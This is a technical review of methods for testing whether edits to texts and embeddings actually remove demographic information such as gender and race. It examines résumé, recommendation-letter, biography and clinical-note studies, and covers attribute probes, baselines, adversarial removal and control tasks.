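Llama 2 has about a hundred times as many weights as DistilBERT and did no better. The differences in the table are too small to rank the probes, since sampling error on about 900 test letters is roughly 0.035 in either direction. But five versions of the test, including one that reduces a letter to a list of topics, detected a similarly weak gender signal. This makes it less likely that a training problem is hiding a strong signal, as one did with the n2c2 notes after one epoch. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and a current model might find more.

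Prompting requires no training, so the analyst does not have to choose a number of epochs and needs labels only to score the guesses. Current models can process documents far longer than 512 tokens. A prompted model can use general knowledge, for instance that doctors mostly prescribe Flomax to men, even if only one note in the collection mentions the drug. But it cannot learn patterns specific to a collection unless the prompt includes labelled examples. For example, a model that receives a single German résumé cannot infer that *Fachkraft* is a proxy for the protected attribute in that collection.

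A prompted language model's guesses also reflect its own associations, which may not fit the texts. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama 3.3 mistook many women for men because they discussed technical subjects. A trained probe could have learned from the labels that many women in the study discuss these subjects. Results also depend on the choice of model, as Lee's test with exam answers showed, and a low score may reflect refusals to guess.

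The following table compares the four kinds of probe. For each, a score reliably above chance on texts by new people shows that the information is present.

| Probe | What it detects well | What it can miss | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, unmodified embeddings | Attributes that account for much of the difference between documents | Signals that are small in the embedding, and text beyond the model's length limit | The attribute does not dominate the embedding, but both the embedding and the text may still contain it |
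| Word counts with logistic regression | Single words that are more common in one group, anywhere in the document | Word order, context and words that matter only in combination | Single words do not separate the groups, though combinations might |
| Fine-tuned language model | Weak cues, combinations of cues and habits specific to the collection | Cues that are too rare or need more training, and text beyond the length limit | Little, unless the score has stopped rising with more epochs, more data and other settings |
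| Prompted large language model | Cues that fit general knowledge, even if they occur only once | Habits specific to the collection, and people who do not fit the model's stereotypes | This model did not recognise the cues or refused to answer, and a trained probe may still succeed |

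## What classifiers still find in edited biographies, letters and résumés

Researchers have run these probes on many kinds of text besides patient notes. Reported accuracy at predicting gender from the edited text ranges from barely above chance to 96%. Some of the variation comes from real differences between the texts, and the rest comes from how the researchers obtained their labels, how they split the texts into training and test sets, and which chance level they used.

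### A neutral word that marks women

In the German résumé experiment, Leininger and colleagues randomly sampled 30 questionnaires that job seekers had completed for a German job-matching company, with no name, age or gender on them. They paired each questionnaire with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women, so only the name varied within each questionnaire. Five language models then each wrote a résumé for every pair, 1,200 per model. Half of the names are male, so guessing gender at random gives an accuracy of 0.50.

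The researchers deleted the personal details and every other mention of the name, then neutralised gendered word forms. "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater", and pairs such as "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman) became the joint form "Kauf-mann/-frau". Their probe was logistic regression on word counts, with a penalty that keeps a short list of useful words and sets the weights of the rest to zero. The table shows averages over 30 repetitions for three of the models.

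| Author of the résumés | Accuracy, gender | Words the probe used | Main sign of a woman | Main sign of a man | Accuracy, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.825 | 4.9 | Fachkraft | Fach-mann/-frau | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 6.9 | Fachkraft | Profi | 0.521 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.670 | 11.0 | Fachkraft | Sport | 0.500 |

The probe selected "Fachkraft" in all 30 repetitions for all three models. In the patient notes, the gender signal left after editing was spread over thousands of weak cues, but here about five words were enough for an accuracy of 0.825. An editor could delete those words, but would have to run the probe first to identify them. The words also depend on which model wrote the text, since "Profi" (a professional) indicated a man in Gemini's texts and "Sport" did in Qwen's. Among three sizes of Qwen, accuracy rose only from 0.636 to 0.687,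 so the developer mattered more than the size of the model.

Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt when asking a language model for help. This precaution is stronger than any later edit, because the model cannot adjust its wording to a name it never receives.

The ethnicity scores partly reflect how the probe was chosen. To avoid fitting chance patterns, the researchers used the simplest version of the probe whose error was close to the lowest. When the signal is weak, that version uses no words and gives every résumé the same answer, which is right exactly half the time. The AUC supports this reading. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. With 240 test résumés, random scores would produce AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.037.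 For ChatGPT's résumés it was 0.005, so the probe must have given nearly all of them the same score. When the probe did use a word, it was usually "Muttersprache" (mother tongue), mostly from the phrase "Türkisch (Muttersprache)". The signal for ethnicity was therefore much weaker than for gender, but the score of 0.500 does not show that there was none. On the largest Qwen model's résumés, the probe reached 0.566.

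### Keeping related texts on one side of the split

Each questionnaire produced 40 résumés with the same qualifications. Leininger and colleagues kept those 40 together when splitting the data. In each repetition, they trained the probe on résumés from 24 questionnaires and tested it on résumés from the other six.

If they had divided the 1,200 résumés at random instead, both sets would have contained résumés from every questionnaire. A language model might tend to mention a forklift licence in the male versions of one warehouse worker's résumé, and first-aid training in the female versions of one carer's. The probe could learn a habit like this for each of the 30 people and use it on test résumés about the same people. Its score would be accurate for them but too high for an employer whose applicants are all new.

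The risk is greater when all the texts about a person have the same label, as in the patient notes. In the German experiment, recognising the questionnaire does not reveal the gender, because each one has 20 male and 20 female names. All the recommendation letters for an applicant do have the same label, and applicants for American residencies usually submit several. Alexander and colleagues divided the letters at random and do not mention grouping them by applicant. Their scores after the edit were only slightly above chance, so even a small amount of recognition could explain part of the remaining signal.

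Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, avoided the problem when they predicted race from nursing notes. They used only each patient's first hospital stay and, for their main probes, merged all of its notes into a single document. They also chose not to use Clinical BERT because it had already been trained on MIMIC-III.

Grouping by questionnaire still leaves the same 40 names in both the training and test sets. If a language model's texts had a pattern tied to one woman's first name, the German probe could have learned that pattern as a sign of gender. A stricter test would also hold out some of the names.

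### The majority-class trap

On the recommendation letters with only explicit gender cues replaced, the best accuracy was 0.633, compared with 0.69 for always answering "male". Alexander and colleagues report up to 68% accuracy in their abstract, but no probe in their results reached that on these letters. The closest figures, 0.685 and 0.690, come from the letters with masked proxies, where Llama 2 labelled nearly every letter male.

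They therefore emphasise a different measure, macro-F1. The F1 score for one group combines precision (how often a guess of that group is right) with recall (the share of the group's members that the classifier finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the two groups' F1 scores. A program that always answers "male" has a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 1 for men, so its F1 for men is 0.817. Its F1 for women is 0, which makes its macro-F1 0.408. A program that answers "male" at random 69% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.69 for men and 0.31 for women, and a macro-F1 of 0.50. No other rate of random guessing gives a higher expected macro-F1, so 0.50 is a fair chance level.

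| Letters | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues replaced | 0.577 | 0.553 | 0.561 |
| Also masked: words chosen by SHAP | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.408 |
| Also masked: words chosen by TF-IDF | 0.563 | 0.530 | 0.407 |

The top row shows that a little information about gender survived. On the original letters, DistilBERT's macro-F1 was 0.999, so nearly all of the gender information the probe could use was in pronouns, titles and similar words.

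The lower rows show what happened when Alexander and colleagues masked the strongest remaining proxies and retrained the probes. They chose the words with SHAP, which estimates how far each word pushes a model's prediction towards one answer, and with TF-IDF, which finds words that are more distinctive of one group's letters. Each method supplied the top ten nouns, top ten verbs and top ten adjectives for each gender, up to 60 words in all. The researchers present the lower scores as improvements. Llama 2 had the largest drop, 15 points, but its new score of 0.408 is exactly the macro-F1 of always answering "male", so it is no evidence about what the text still contains. DistilBERT and RoBERTa lost between 0.003 and 0.027, which is within the range of chance on about 900 test letters.

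The same trap affects a study of biographies. Saran and George, in *Bias Aware AI*, a 2026 student report from the University at Buffalo, describe and extend an earlier project on two collections of Wikipedia biographies and one of *New York Times* obituaries. The edit had three steps:

1. Replace titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" with "Mx."
2. Replace gendered pronouns with "they", "them" and "their".
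3. Replace names with "This person", and gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "actress" with "performer".

The project tested three probes: logistic regression on word counts, a fine-tuned BERT, and LLaMA-2, which was prompted without any training on the task. The table combines the accuracies that Saran and George report with the share of men in each collection, which they report separately. The last column compares each probe with a baseline that always answers "male" and shows what share of the baseline's errors the probe avoided. A score of 0% means the probe did no better than the baseline, and 100% means it was always right.

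| Collection | Always "male" | Probe | Accuracy after all edits | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBios | 83% | Word counts | 86.5% | 21% |
| WikiBios | 83% | BERT | 88.2% | 31% |
| WikiBios | 83% | LLaMA-2 | 82.8% | none |
| Wikipedia biographies | 70% | Word counts | 92.7% | 76% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 70% | BERT | 87.7% | 59% |
| Obituaries | 82% | Word counts | 89.2% | 40% |
| Obituaries | 82% | BERT | 96.4% | 80% |
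| Obituaries | 82% | LLaMA-2 | 86.5% | 25% |

BERT scored 88.2% on WikiBios and 87.7% on the other Wikipedia collection. Compared with always guessing the more common gender, it avoided nearly twice as large a share of the errors on the second collection as on WikiBios. Saran and George describe LLaMA-2's 82.8% as well above chance, although always answering "male" would have scored 83%.

That figure does not prove the opposite either. If LLaMA-2 had been right about 85% of the men and 73% of the women, its overall accuracy would also have been 83%, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. A prompted model has no information that 83% of the biographies are about men, so it may well have guessed "female" too often to reach a high accuracy while still detecting many real cues. Only the accuracy within each group could show whether it did, and Saran and George do not report it.

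Unequal group sizes can also distort comparisons of word counts. Saran and George examined why "air" predicts that an obituary is about a man. Military phrases such as "air force" occurred 1,174 times in men's obituaries and 21 times in women's, a ratio of 56 to 1. Phrases such as "fresh air" occurred 156 times in men's and 95 times in women's, a ratio of 1.6 to 1, which they describe as much more balanced. But the collection has about 4.6 obituaries of men for each one of a woman. Per obituary, the military phrases were about 12 times as common for men, so the main finding holds, while phrases such as "fresh air" were nearly three times as common for women. "Air" is therefore a proxy for men in one context and for women in another, and a probe that learns a single weight for the word can use only the stronger association.

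### Labels made from the deleted words

The biographies and obituaries came without reliable gender labels, so the Buffalo project labeled a text "male" if it had more masculine than feminine pronouns. The edit then removed the pronouns used for labeling.

If gender labels come from counting pronouns, a probe can get its score before the edit by copying that rule, as may have happened with the n2c2 notes. The rule also affects the score after the edit. An obituary of a woman that is mainly about her husband's career may contain more "he" than "she" and so be labelled "male". A probe that correctly recognises the subject as a woman is then marked wrong, while one that has learned to associate long accounts of a husband's career with the label "male" is marked right. The second probe is partly predicting whom the original text was mostly about, which is related to the subject's gender but not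 the same.

Labels from outside the text avoid this problem. Alexander and colleagues used applicants' self-reported gender, Adam and colleagues used patients' self-reported race, and Leininger and colleagues assigned the names themselves.

When labels come from pronouns, unedited texts should be very easy to classify. DistilBERT's accuracy was 0.999 on recommendation letters that still contained their pronouns. But the word-count probe was right for only 91.1% of WikiBios after step 1, which is described as replacing only titles. Elsewhere, Saran and George describe the step 1 texts as having lost their pronouns too, which would explain the lower figure. In that case, the fall from 91.1% to 86.5% measures only the effect of the later edits to names and nouns.

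Saran and George's account of retraining is also inconsistent. They tested probes on fully edited texts after training them on either the lightly edited step 1 texts or fully edited ones. They write that training on the lightly edited texts worked better for WikiBios, and suggest that those texts contain more signal to learn from. But their word-count probe did worse that way, scoring 84.4%, compared with 86.5% after training on fully edited texts. The figures are more plausible than the explanation, since a probe trained on lightly edited texts relies on words that the full edit removes.

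### Occupation as a proxy that editors want to keep

Much of the research on biographies uses a collection of about 400,000 online biographies in 28 occupations. *Bias in Bios* (2019) introduced the collection to predict a person's occupation from their biography without its first sentence, which usually states the occupation. It compared classifiers on the full text with classifiers on "scrubbed" text, which had explicit gender indicators such as first names and pronouns removed.

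In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) ran the gender test on the same collection. They replaced every first name with "Sam" and other gendered words with neutral ones from a dictionary, then fine-tuned RoBERTa for five epochs on each version. Accuracy was 99% on the original biographies and 90% on the edited ones.

Their probe had far more training than the one that failed on the n2c2 patient notes, which was trained for one epoch, or about 27 weight updates. If the gender runs used the settings the paper gives for its other models (70% of the texts for training, in batches of eight), their five epochs came to about 170,000 updates.

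The fair comparison for the 90% is 62%, not 50%. Jourdan and colleagues calculate that someone who knew only each person's occupation would be right that often by always guessing the gender more common in it. An edit that leaves the occupation fully recognisable cannot lower the best possible gender score below 62%. The other 28 points must come from something besides the occupation, such as the way people describe their work.

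The floor can be much higher when a collection covers fewer jobs. In *GenWriter*, Soundararajan and Delany (2025) tested their method on 9,764 biographies of nurses and surgeons from the same collection, in which 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. Guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon would be right 88% of the time. A probe that scored 88% after an edit might have detected only the person's job, which the downstream task needs.

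The Buffalo project sorted 1,200 of LLaMA-2's explanations for its gender predictions into six groups, and the largest (28%) also relied on a job or career. Another 21% relied on names that the edit had missed, such as middle names and names from outside the English-speaking world. In one explanation, the model gave the reason that a player in the Russian second division was likely to be a man because women's football is less common there. A language model's explanation does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer, but an editor can still remove the missed names.

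### When the replacement becomes the clue

The German edit replaced both "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" with "Fach-mann/-frau", which created a new proxy for gender. In ChatGPT's résumés, the joint form then indicated a man in all 30 repetitions.

Merging two gendered words hides gender only if men get the masculine word as often as women get the feminine one. Suppose the language model writes "Fachmann" in 60 of 100 men's résumés, while in 100 women's résumés it writes "Fachkraft" in 60 and "Fachfrau" in only five. After the edit merges "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" into a joint form, that form appears in 60 men's résumés and five women's.

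Saran and George found a similar effect in WikiBios. Before gendered nouns were replaced with neutral ones, "actress" was the strongest predictor that a biography was about a woman. Afterwards "performer" predicted a woman, even though it had replaced both "actress" and "actor". This is probably because acting accounts for a larger share of the women with Wikipedia biographies than of the men. Neutral job titles cannot remove that difference, because it comes from who the biographies are about.

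A placeholder that is identical for everyone can still leak information through how often it occurs. In the recommendation letters, tokens such as "IDENTIFIER" replaced the applicants' names. When Alexander and colleagues ranked nouns by how distinctive they were of women's letters, "identifier" came third. The cause is unclear, but writers may repeat women's names more often, or the software that removed the names may have worked differently on men's and women's letters. The "Sam" that Jourdan and colleagues inserted could have the same flaw if writers use women's first names more often than men's.

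Masking proxies has a similar weakness. A mask symbol hides which word the writer used but still shows that it was on the list. If most of the listed words are typical of women's letters, a letter with many masks is more likely to be a woman's. Drawing equal numbers of words from both genders' lists, as Alexander and colleagues did, reduces this risk but does not remove it, because some words are used far more often than others.

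Rewriting text with a language model can also introduce new words. Soundararajan and Delany asked GPT-4o to rewrite each biography as a person of the other gender would have written it, while keeping the name and pronouns. GPT-4o added words such as "skilled" and "dedicated", which often appear in published lists of gendered vocabulary.

Their system, GenWriter, restricts the model more tightly. For each sentence about a woman, it searches men's biographies, with personal details blanked out, for the most similar sentence on the same subject, such as education. GPT-4o then fills the blanks with the woman's details. For men, the system searches women's biographies. If it finds no close match, it leaves the sentence unchanged.

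Soundararajan and Delany trained BERT to distinguish nurses from surgeons on 300 biographies, either original or rewritten, and measured the gender gap in how often it recognised each profession. For nurses, the gap was 9 percentage points after training on the originals, 5 after GPT-4o's free rewriting and 1 after GenWriter. For surgeons, it was 8, 7 and 3. They treat the smaller gaps as evidence that the rewriting hid gender, but they did not test whether a classifier could predict gender from the rewritten texts. It would probably have been right almost every time, because those texts still contained names and pronouns.

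If every woman's biography took on the typical phrasing of men's and vice versa, a retrained probe would learn the reversed rule and score as well as before, even without names and pronouns. GenWriter also leaves a blank such as "[University]" when the original biography lacks the detail. Blanks typical of one group's biographies would then become a sign of the other group.

An analyst can check whether the replacement words reveal the attribute by training a word-count probe on the edited texts and seeing whether those words get some of the largest weights. This takes minutes and catches a bad replacement before anyone relies on the edit.

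### Deleting the strongest words that remain

The words that indicate race are harder to list than those that indicate gender, since English has no racial pronouns. Adam and colleagues used nursing notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III and 29,807 from a New York hospital, all of whom described themselves as Black or White. They trained a word-count probe to predict race, read its most predictive words, and deleted the ones that state a race: "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". In the New York notes, they also deleted neighbourhoods, area codes and hospitals that were proxies for race.

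After the deletions, their best probe, which combined two word-count models, had an AUC of 0.83 on the MIMIC-III notes and 0.78 on the New York notes. Chance is 0.5 regardless of group sizes. Accuracy would have been misleading for MIMIC-III because about 90% of the patients were White, so a program that always answered "White" would have been right about 90% of the time. The AUC also stayed above 0.7 in every subgroup they checked, including patients with diabetes and patients in each type of hospital unit.

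An earlier study of the same database reached an AUC of only 0.62 and concluded that race was hard to predict from notes. Adam and colleagues point out that that study had combined all non-White patients into one group. Patients in a mixed group share less vocabulary, so how researchers define the attribute can decide whether a probe seems to find it.

Some surviving proxies reflect real differences in health, such as "sickle", from sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others may reflect differences in care. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, but nurses should record these symptoms for everyone, so they may be missing them on darker skin. Among notes on married women, 64% of those for White patients mentioned a husband, compared with 50% of those for Black patients. "Difficult" predicted that a patient was Black, partly because of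 "difficult stick", meaning that a nurse had trouble finding a vein, and partly because of the more subjective "very difficult".

Adam and colleagues then removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the MIMIC-III notes. The AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.73, so the remaining text still predicted race. In the recommendation letters, masking up to 60 words lowered the scores of the two working probes by at most 0.027. Those scores were already close to chance, but some signal remained after masking.

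The two experiments also show how uncertain a list of proxies is. In the letters, "leadership" was slightly more distinctive of women according to TF-IDF. But when Alexander and colleagues masked it in letters that DistilBERT had classified correctly, nine predictions changed from male to female and only three from female to male, so the model had treated the word as a sign of a man. An editor who wants to explain or balance the proxies cannot assume that a word count and a fine-tuned model associate a word with the same gender.

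### Can human readers find the same signals?

A human check of the edited text offers little protection if a probe relies on cues that people would not notice. To test whether people could identify race from edited notes, Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten notes each, five about Black patients and five about White patients. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were correct for 70% of the White patients and 37% of the Black patients, which suggests that many answered "White" by default. They called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. Of the 43 answers they gave with "some idea" of the patient's race, 40% were right.

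The researchers conclude that models can detect race in these notes and human experts cannot. But they chose the ten notes by how the model had performed on them: four it had classified correctly, four it had classified wrongly, and two on which it was undecided. On those notes the model would be right about half the time, slightly less often than the physicians. The model's AUC of 0.83 came from a different task, in which it had every note from a patient's stay, while each physician judged single notes.

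The selection also makes the physicians' figure hard to generalise. Notes that mislead a model are probably unusual and may mislead people as well. An example would be a note about a Black patient that mentions things nurses more often write about White patients. A fair comparison would give physicians and models the same randomly chosen patients and the same amount of text. The physicians' low confidence is better evidence that they could not recognise race in the notes, because it does not depend on how the model performed.

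## What a fall in the score does and does not establish

Suppose an attribute classifier predicts gender with 90% accuracy before an edit and 60% after it. The drop supports the claim that this kind of classifier, trained in this way on this number of texts, now extracts less information about gender. It does not establish that the edited texts contain less of it.

If the edit applies the same rule to every text, whoever the text is about, the best possible classifier cannot become more accurate, because anyone could use a classifier of edited texts on the original texts by editing them first. The demographic information has therefore either decreased or stayed the same. A lower score does not establish which, because a badly trained probe or a small test set can also lower it.

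### Training that is too short or on the wrong texts

The gender score on the n2c2 patient notes collapsed after one epoch and recovered after ten, so the analyst should keep training until the score on held-out texts stops rising. A probe also starts from partly random weights, and an unlucky start can leave its score well below the best it can reach. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained each of their main probes three times from different starting weights and reported the highest score. They were testing a method that removes gender or race from embeddings, and warn that weak probes make such methods look more effective than they are.

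A probe trained on the original texts can fail on the edited ones merely because its old cues have changed, so its failure can be misleading. Simai and colleagues tried to convert each of Llama 2's internal representations of biographies to the other gender. One of their methods, activation addition, shifts a representation by a fixed vector. After this shift, Llama 2's unchanged output layer favoured words of the new gender for 92.6% of the biographies. But new probes trained on the converted representations recovered the person's original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the conversion. The conversion had probably pushed men's and women's representations in opposite directions, which made them easier to separate.

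If an editor swapped "he" and "she" throughout a collection, a probe trained on the original text would be wrong almost every time, but one retrained on the edited text would be right as often as before.

### Damage to the text as a whole

An edit can lower the gender score by making the texts less informative about everything. To test for this, the analyst can pick, for each word on the deletion list, a random word outside the list that occurs about as often, delete these substitutes from a fresh copy of the texts, retrain the probe, and compare the scores. Matching the frequency matters because deleting "she" changes most of the notes about women, while deleting a rare drug name changes only a few. Very common words have few close matches, so the analyst may have to use words such as "the" and "with" as substitutes for pronouns.

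If the gender score falls from 90% to 60% after the real edit but only to 88% after the random one, the listed words were particularly useful for predicting gender. If it falls to 64% after the random edit, most of the loss came from the amount of text deleted. One random draw can be unusual, so the comparison is more reliable when repeated several times.

Minot and colleagues' diagnosis scores serve a similar purpose, and researchers who edit embeddings use similar checks. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) compare removal methods only at points where a second score, such as accuracy at predicting occupation, has dropped by no more than a set limit of 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. Without such a limit, a method that also destroys useful information can look like the best one. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept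 Erasure*, found that two earlier methods reduced the accuracy of predicting occupation from GPT-2's embeddings of biographies to nearly chance.

### A signal in a form the probe cannot use

Some removal methods work by training a linear probe, removing the direction it relied on from every embedding, and repeating. INLP is one such method. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) applied INLP and other methods to embeddings of single words associated with men or women. They then trained two new probes, one linear and one nonlinear, to predict the gender association.

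| Removal method | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP (linear) | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE (linear) | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| KCE (nonlinear, based on a chosen kernel) | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP (nonlinear, their own method) | 56.6% | 69.9% |

An analyst who used only the linear probe would have ranked RLACE first and considered all four methods nearly successful. Even a mathematical guarantee against linear probes does not ensure that the attribute has been removed. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applied LEACE, which has such a guarantee, and still recovered gender with 96.3% accuracy from word embeddings and 98.6% from biographies.

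Akbari and colleagues test each edited embedding with several nonlinear probes and report the highest score. For the best earlier methods, that score was still 8 to 14 points above chance.

No family of probes is always the strongest. After Simai and colleagues removed race from embeddings of tweets, a nearest-neighbour probe reached 57.3% on one collection, where always guessing the more common group gives 50.1%, while a neural network reached 52.9%. On another collection, with a baseline of 63.1%, the neural network scored highest (64.1%) and the nearest-neighbour probe lowest (62.4%). For edited text, the equivalent of using several families is to run word counts, a fine-tuned model and a prompted model. A second family would have been useful for the German résumés on which the word-count probe scored 0.500 for ethnicity.

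It also helps to ask whether the edit can be undone, because a reversible edit removes no information. Simai and colleagues applied a reversible method called MiMiC to representations of toxic and harmless prompts. New probes could tell the two apart 71.3% of the time, down from 86.8%. Reversing the transformation raised this to 84.9%. The lower score therefore reflected only how hard the transformed representations were for the probes to use.

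### The adversary and the attacker

The best-known warning about falling scores comes from Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 experiments with tweets. They used adversarial training, which builds the attribute classifier into the system that is supposed to lose the information. For sentiment and race, it works as follows:

1. A network called the encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers.
2. One classifier predicts the tweet's sentiment from these numbers, and another, the adversary, predicts the author's race.
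3. Training adjusts the adversary to predict race better.
4. At the same time, it adjusts the encoder in the opposite direction, so that its numbers help the sentiment classifier and mislead the adversary.
5. After training, the researchers freeze the encoder and train a new race classifier, the attacker, on its output.

The attacker has the same design as the adversary and uses the same data, but the encoder can no longer adapt to it. For race and sentiment, accuracy rose from 49.0% for the adversary to 56.0% for the attacker, or 59.7% on new tweets. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results. The table shows accuracy on balanced data, where chance is 50%.

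| Attribute | Ordinary task | Attacker, no adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% | Attacker after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Sentiment | 64.5% | 1.0 points | 56.0% |
| Race | Mention | 71.5% | 3.9 points | 63.1% |
| Gender | Mention | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 58.5% |
| Age | Mention | 59.4% | 0.4 points | 57.3% |

For gender, the adversary's score suggested almost complete removal, while the attacker had lost less than two points.

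Demographic information remained even in the encoder's representations of the tweets it was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, and the attackers were right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time. They also found that the tweets whose writers' race the attackers consistently identified contained rarer words than the others. They suggest that training rarely adjusted the encoder's representation of such words. A large encoder also has many ways to fool one adversary at a given moment without discarding the information.

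Their advice is to verify any such result with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

Choosing among results can also make a score misleadingly low. Avitan and colleagues train a new probe after each step of their removal method, which avoids the 2018 problem. But they then report the score from the step that came closest to chance on the test set, and some of that closeness will be luck. Simai and colleagues report the best of five runs of their method, judged by a combination of low attribute accuracy and high accuracy on the useful task. It is safer to choose the step or run on one set of texts and report its score on another.

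### Whether the signal carries over to new people

A year later, Elazar and four other researchers questioned the 2018 result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019). They distinguished correlations that hold in most contexts, such as that between "as a mother" and gender, from those that hold only in a particular sample or by accident. For example, "bling" might indicate one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. They repeated the age and gender experiments, then tested the attackers on other texts without retraining them. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout the table.

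| Test texts | Age, ordinary encoder | Age, adversarial encoder | Gender, ordinary encoder | Gender, adversarial encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Twitter collection, different authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | Not tested | Not tested | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another labelled Twitter collection | Not tested | Not tested | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
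| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Nearly all the scores are close to chance outside the original collection, even for the encoder that had no adversarial training. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one sample, and that these patterns would not bias the model's decisions on new texts. They recommend testing attribute classifiers on new samples and in other domains.

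The conclusion is too strong in some respects. The attackers predicted age and gender above chance for different authors in the same collection. Those in the second to sixth rows were not retrained, so they were like a probe trained on original texts and tested on edited ones. Their failure on blogs shows that the cues from Twitter did not transfer, but a new attacker trained on blogs might have found other cues. The reply also did not cover race, the attribute in the 49.0% and 56.0% comparison, and it had no second Twitter collection for age.

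The warning against trusting the adversary's score still holds, and Barrett and colleagues say that their results do not affect it. Their own point that a probe's success on one collection may depend on patterns specific to that collection also holds. Editing out those patterns can greatly lower the score without making new texts any safer. A hospital that wants to use its deletion list on next year's notes should test the list on new patients. If it also wants to know what demographic information the new notes still contain, it should retrain the probe on them.

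### Probes that use something other than the attribute

A probe trained to predict gender may base its predictions partly on occupation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the gender signal alone would give 100% accuracy. Their proof covers linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. The probe may use a related feature such as occupation because it widens the margin.

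Suppose an embedding represents each of 100 nurses and surgeons with two numbers, the first for gender and the second for occupation. "After slanted removal" gives each person's position after an editor removes the direction that the probe used. "After exact removal" gives each person's position after the editor removes only the gender number.

| Person | Number of people | Embedding | After slanted removal | After exact removal |
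|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40 | (-1, -1) | 0 | -1 |
| Male surgeon | 40 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | 10 | (-3, 1) | -2.8 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 10 | (3, -1) | 2.8 | -1 |

A probe that uses only the first number separates the genders perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers also does so, with a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. Removing the direction of that sum puts female nurses and male surgeons at the same point. A new probe can then only guess the gender of those 80 people but gets the other 20 right, so its accuracy is 60%. The removal also unintentionally makes occupation equally hard to predict.

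After exact removal, a new gender probe is 80% accurate because it can guess "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon. The worse edit therefore has a lower gender score, even though it still reveals the gender of every female surgeon and male nurse.

Kumar and colleagues found such damage in practice. They applied the removal method INLP to classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted attribute, so a good method should have left the classifiers alone. Whenever the attribute was correlated with the main task, repeated removal reduced them to random guessing on a language-inference task and to below 60% accuracy on two Twitter tasks. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on such classifiers as a sanity check. They also show that an attribute classifier can be equally accurate on two representations even though only one of them has lost the attribute.

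Kumar and colleagues' theory covers edits to embeddings, but masking the words that SHAP identifies in a probe has a similar weakness, because some of those words may describe the person's specialty. An analyst can test whether a gender probe relies on occupation by adapting their spuriousness score. The adapted score compares the probe's accuracy on people who break the pattern, here female surgeons and male nurses, with the accuracy on the same people of a gender probe trained within a single occupation. If these accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is |1 - 60/80| = 0.25. A probe that ignored occupation would score about 0.

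### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has memorised its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, which keeps the inputs but replaces the real labels with random ones. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from its embedding. In the control task, each distinct word received one random label, which it kept wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

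A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points, with accuracy on the real task at 97.2%. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the answer to this problem.

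Documents need a different control because a note rarely occurs twice. Patients do recur, so the analyst can give each patient a random label, shared by all of that patient's notes, and train the probe to predict it. If the probe beats chance on the test notes, it must be recognising patients. Suppose an edit lowers the gender score from 85% to 70% and the control score from 65% to 50%. Selectivity, the gender score minus the control score, is 20 points both before and after the edit, so the edit may have removed only the details that identified individual patients.

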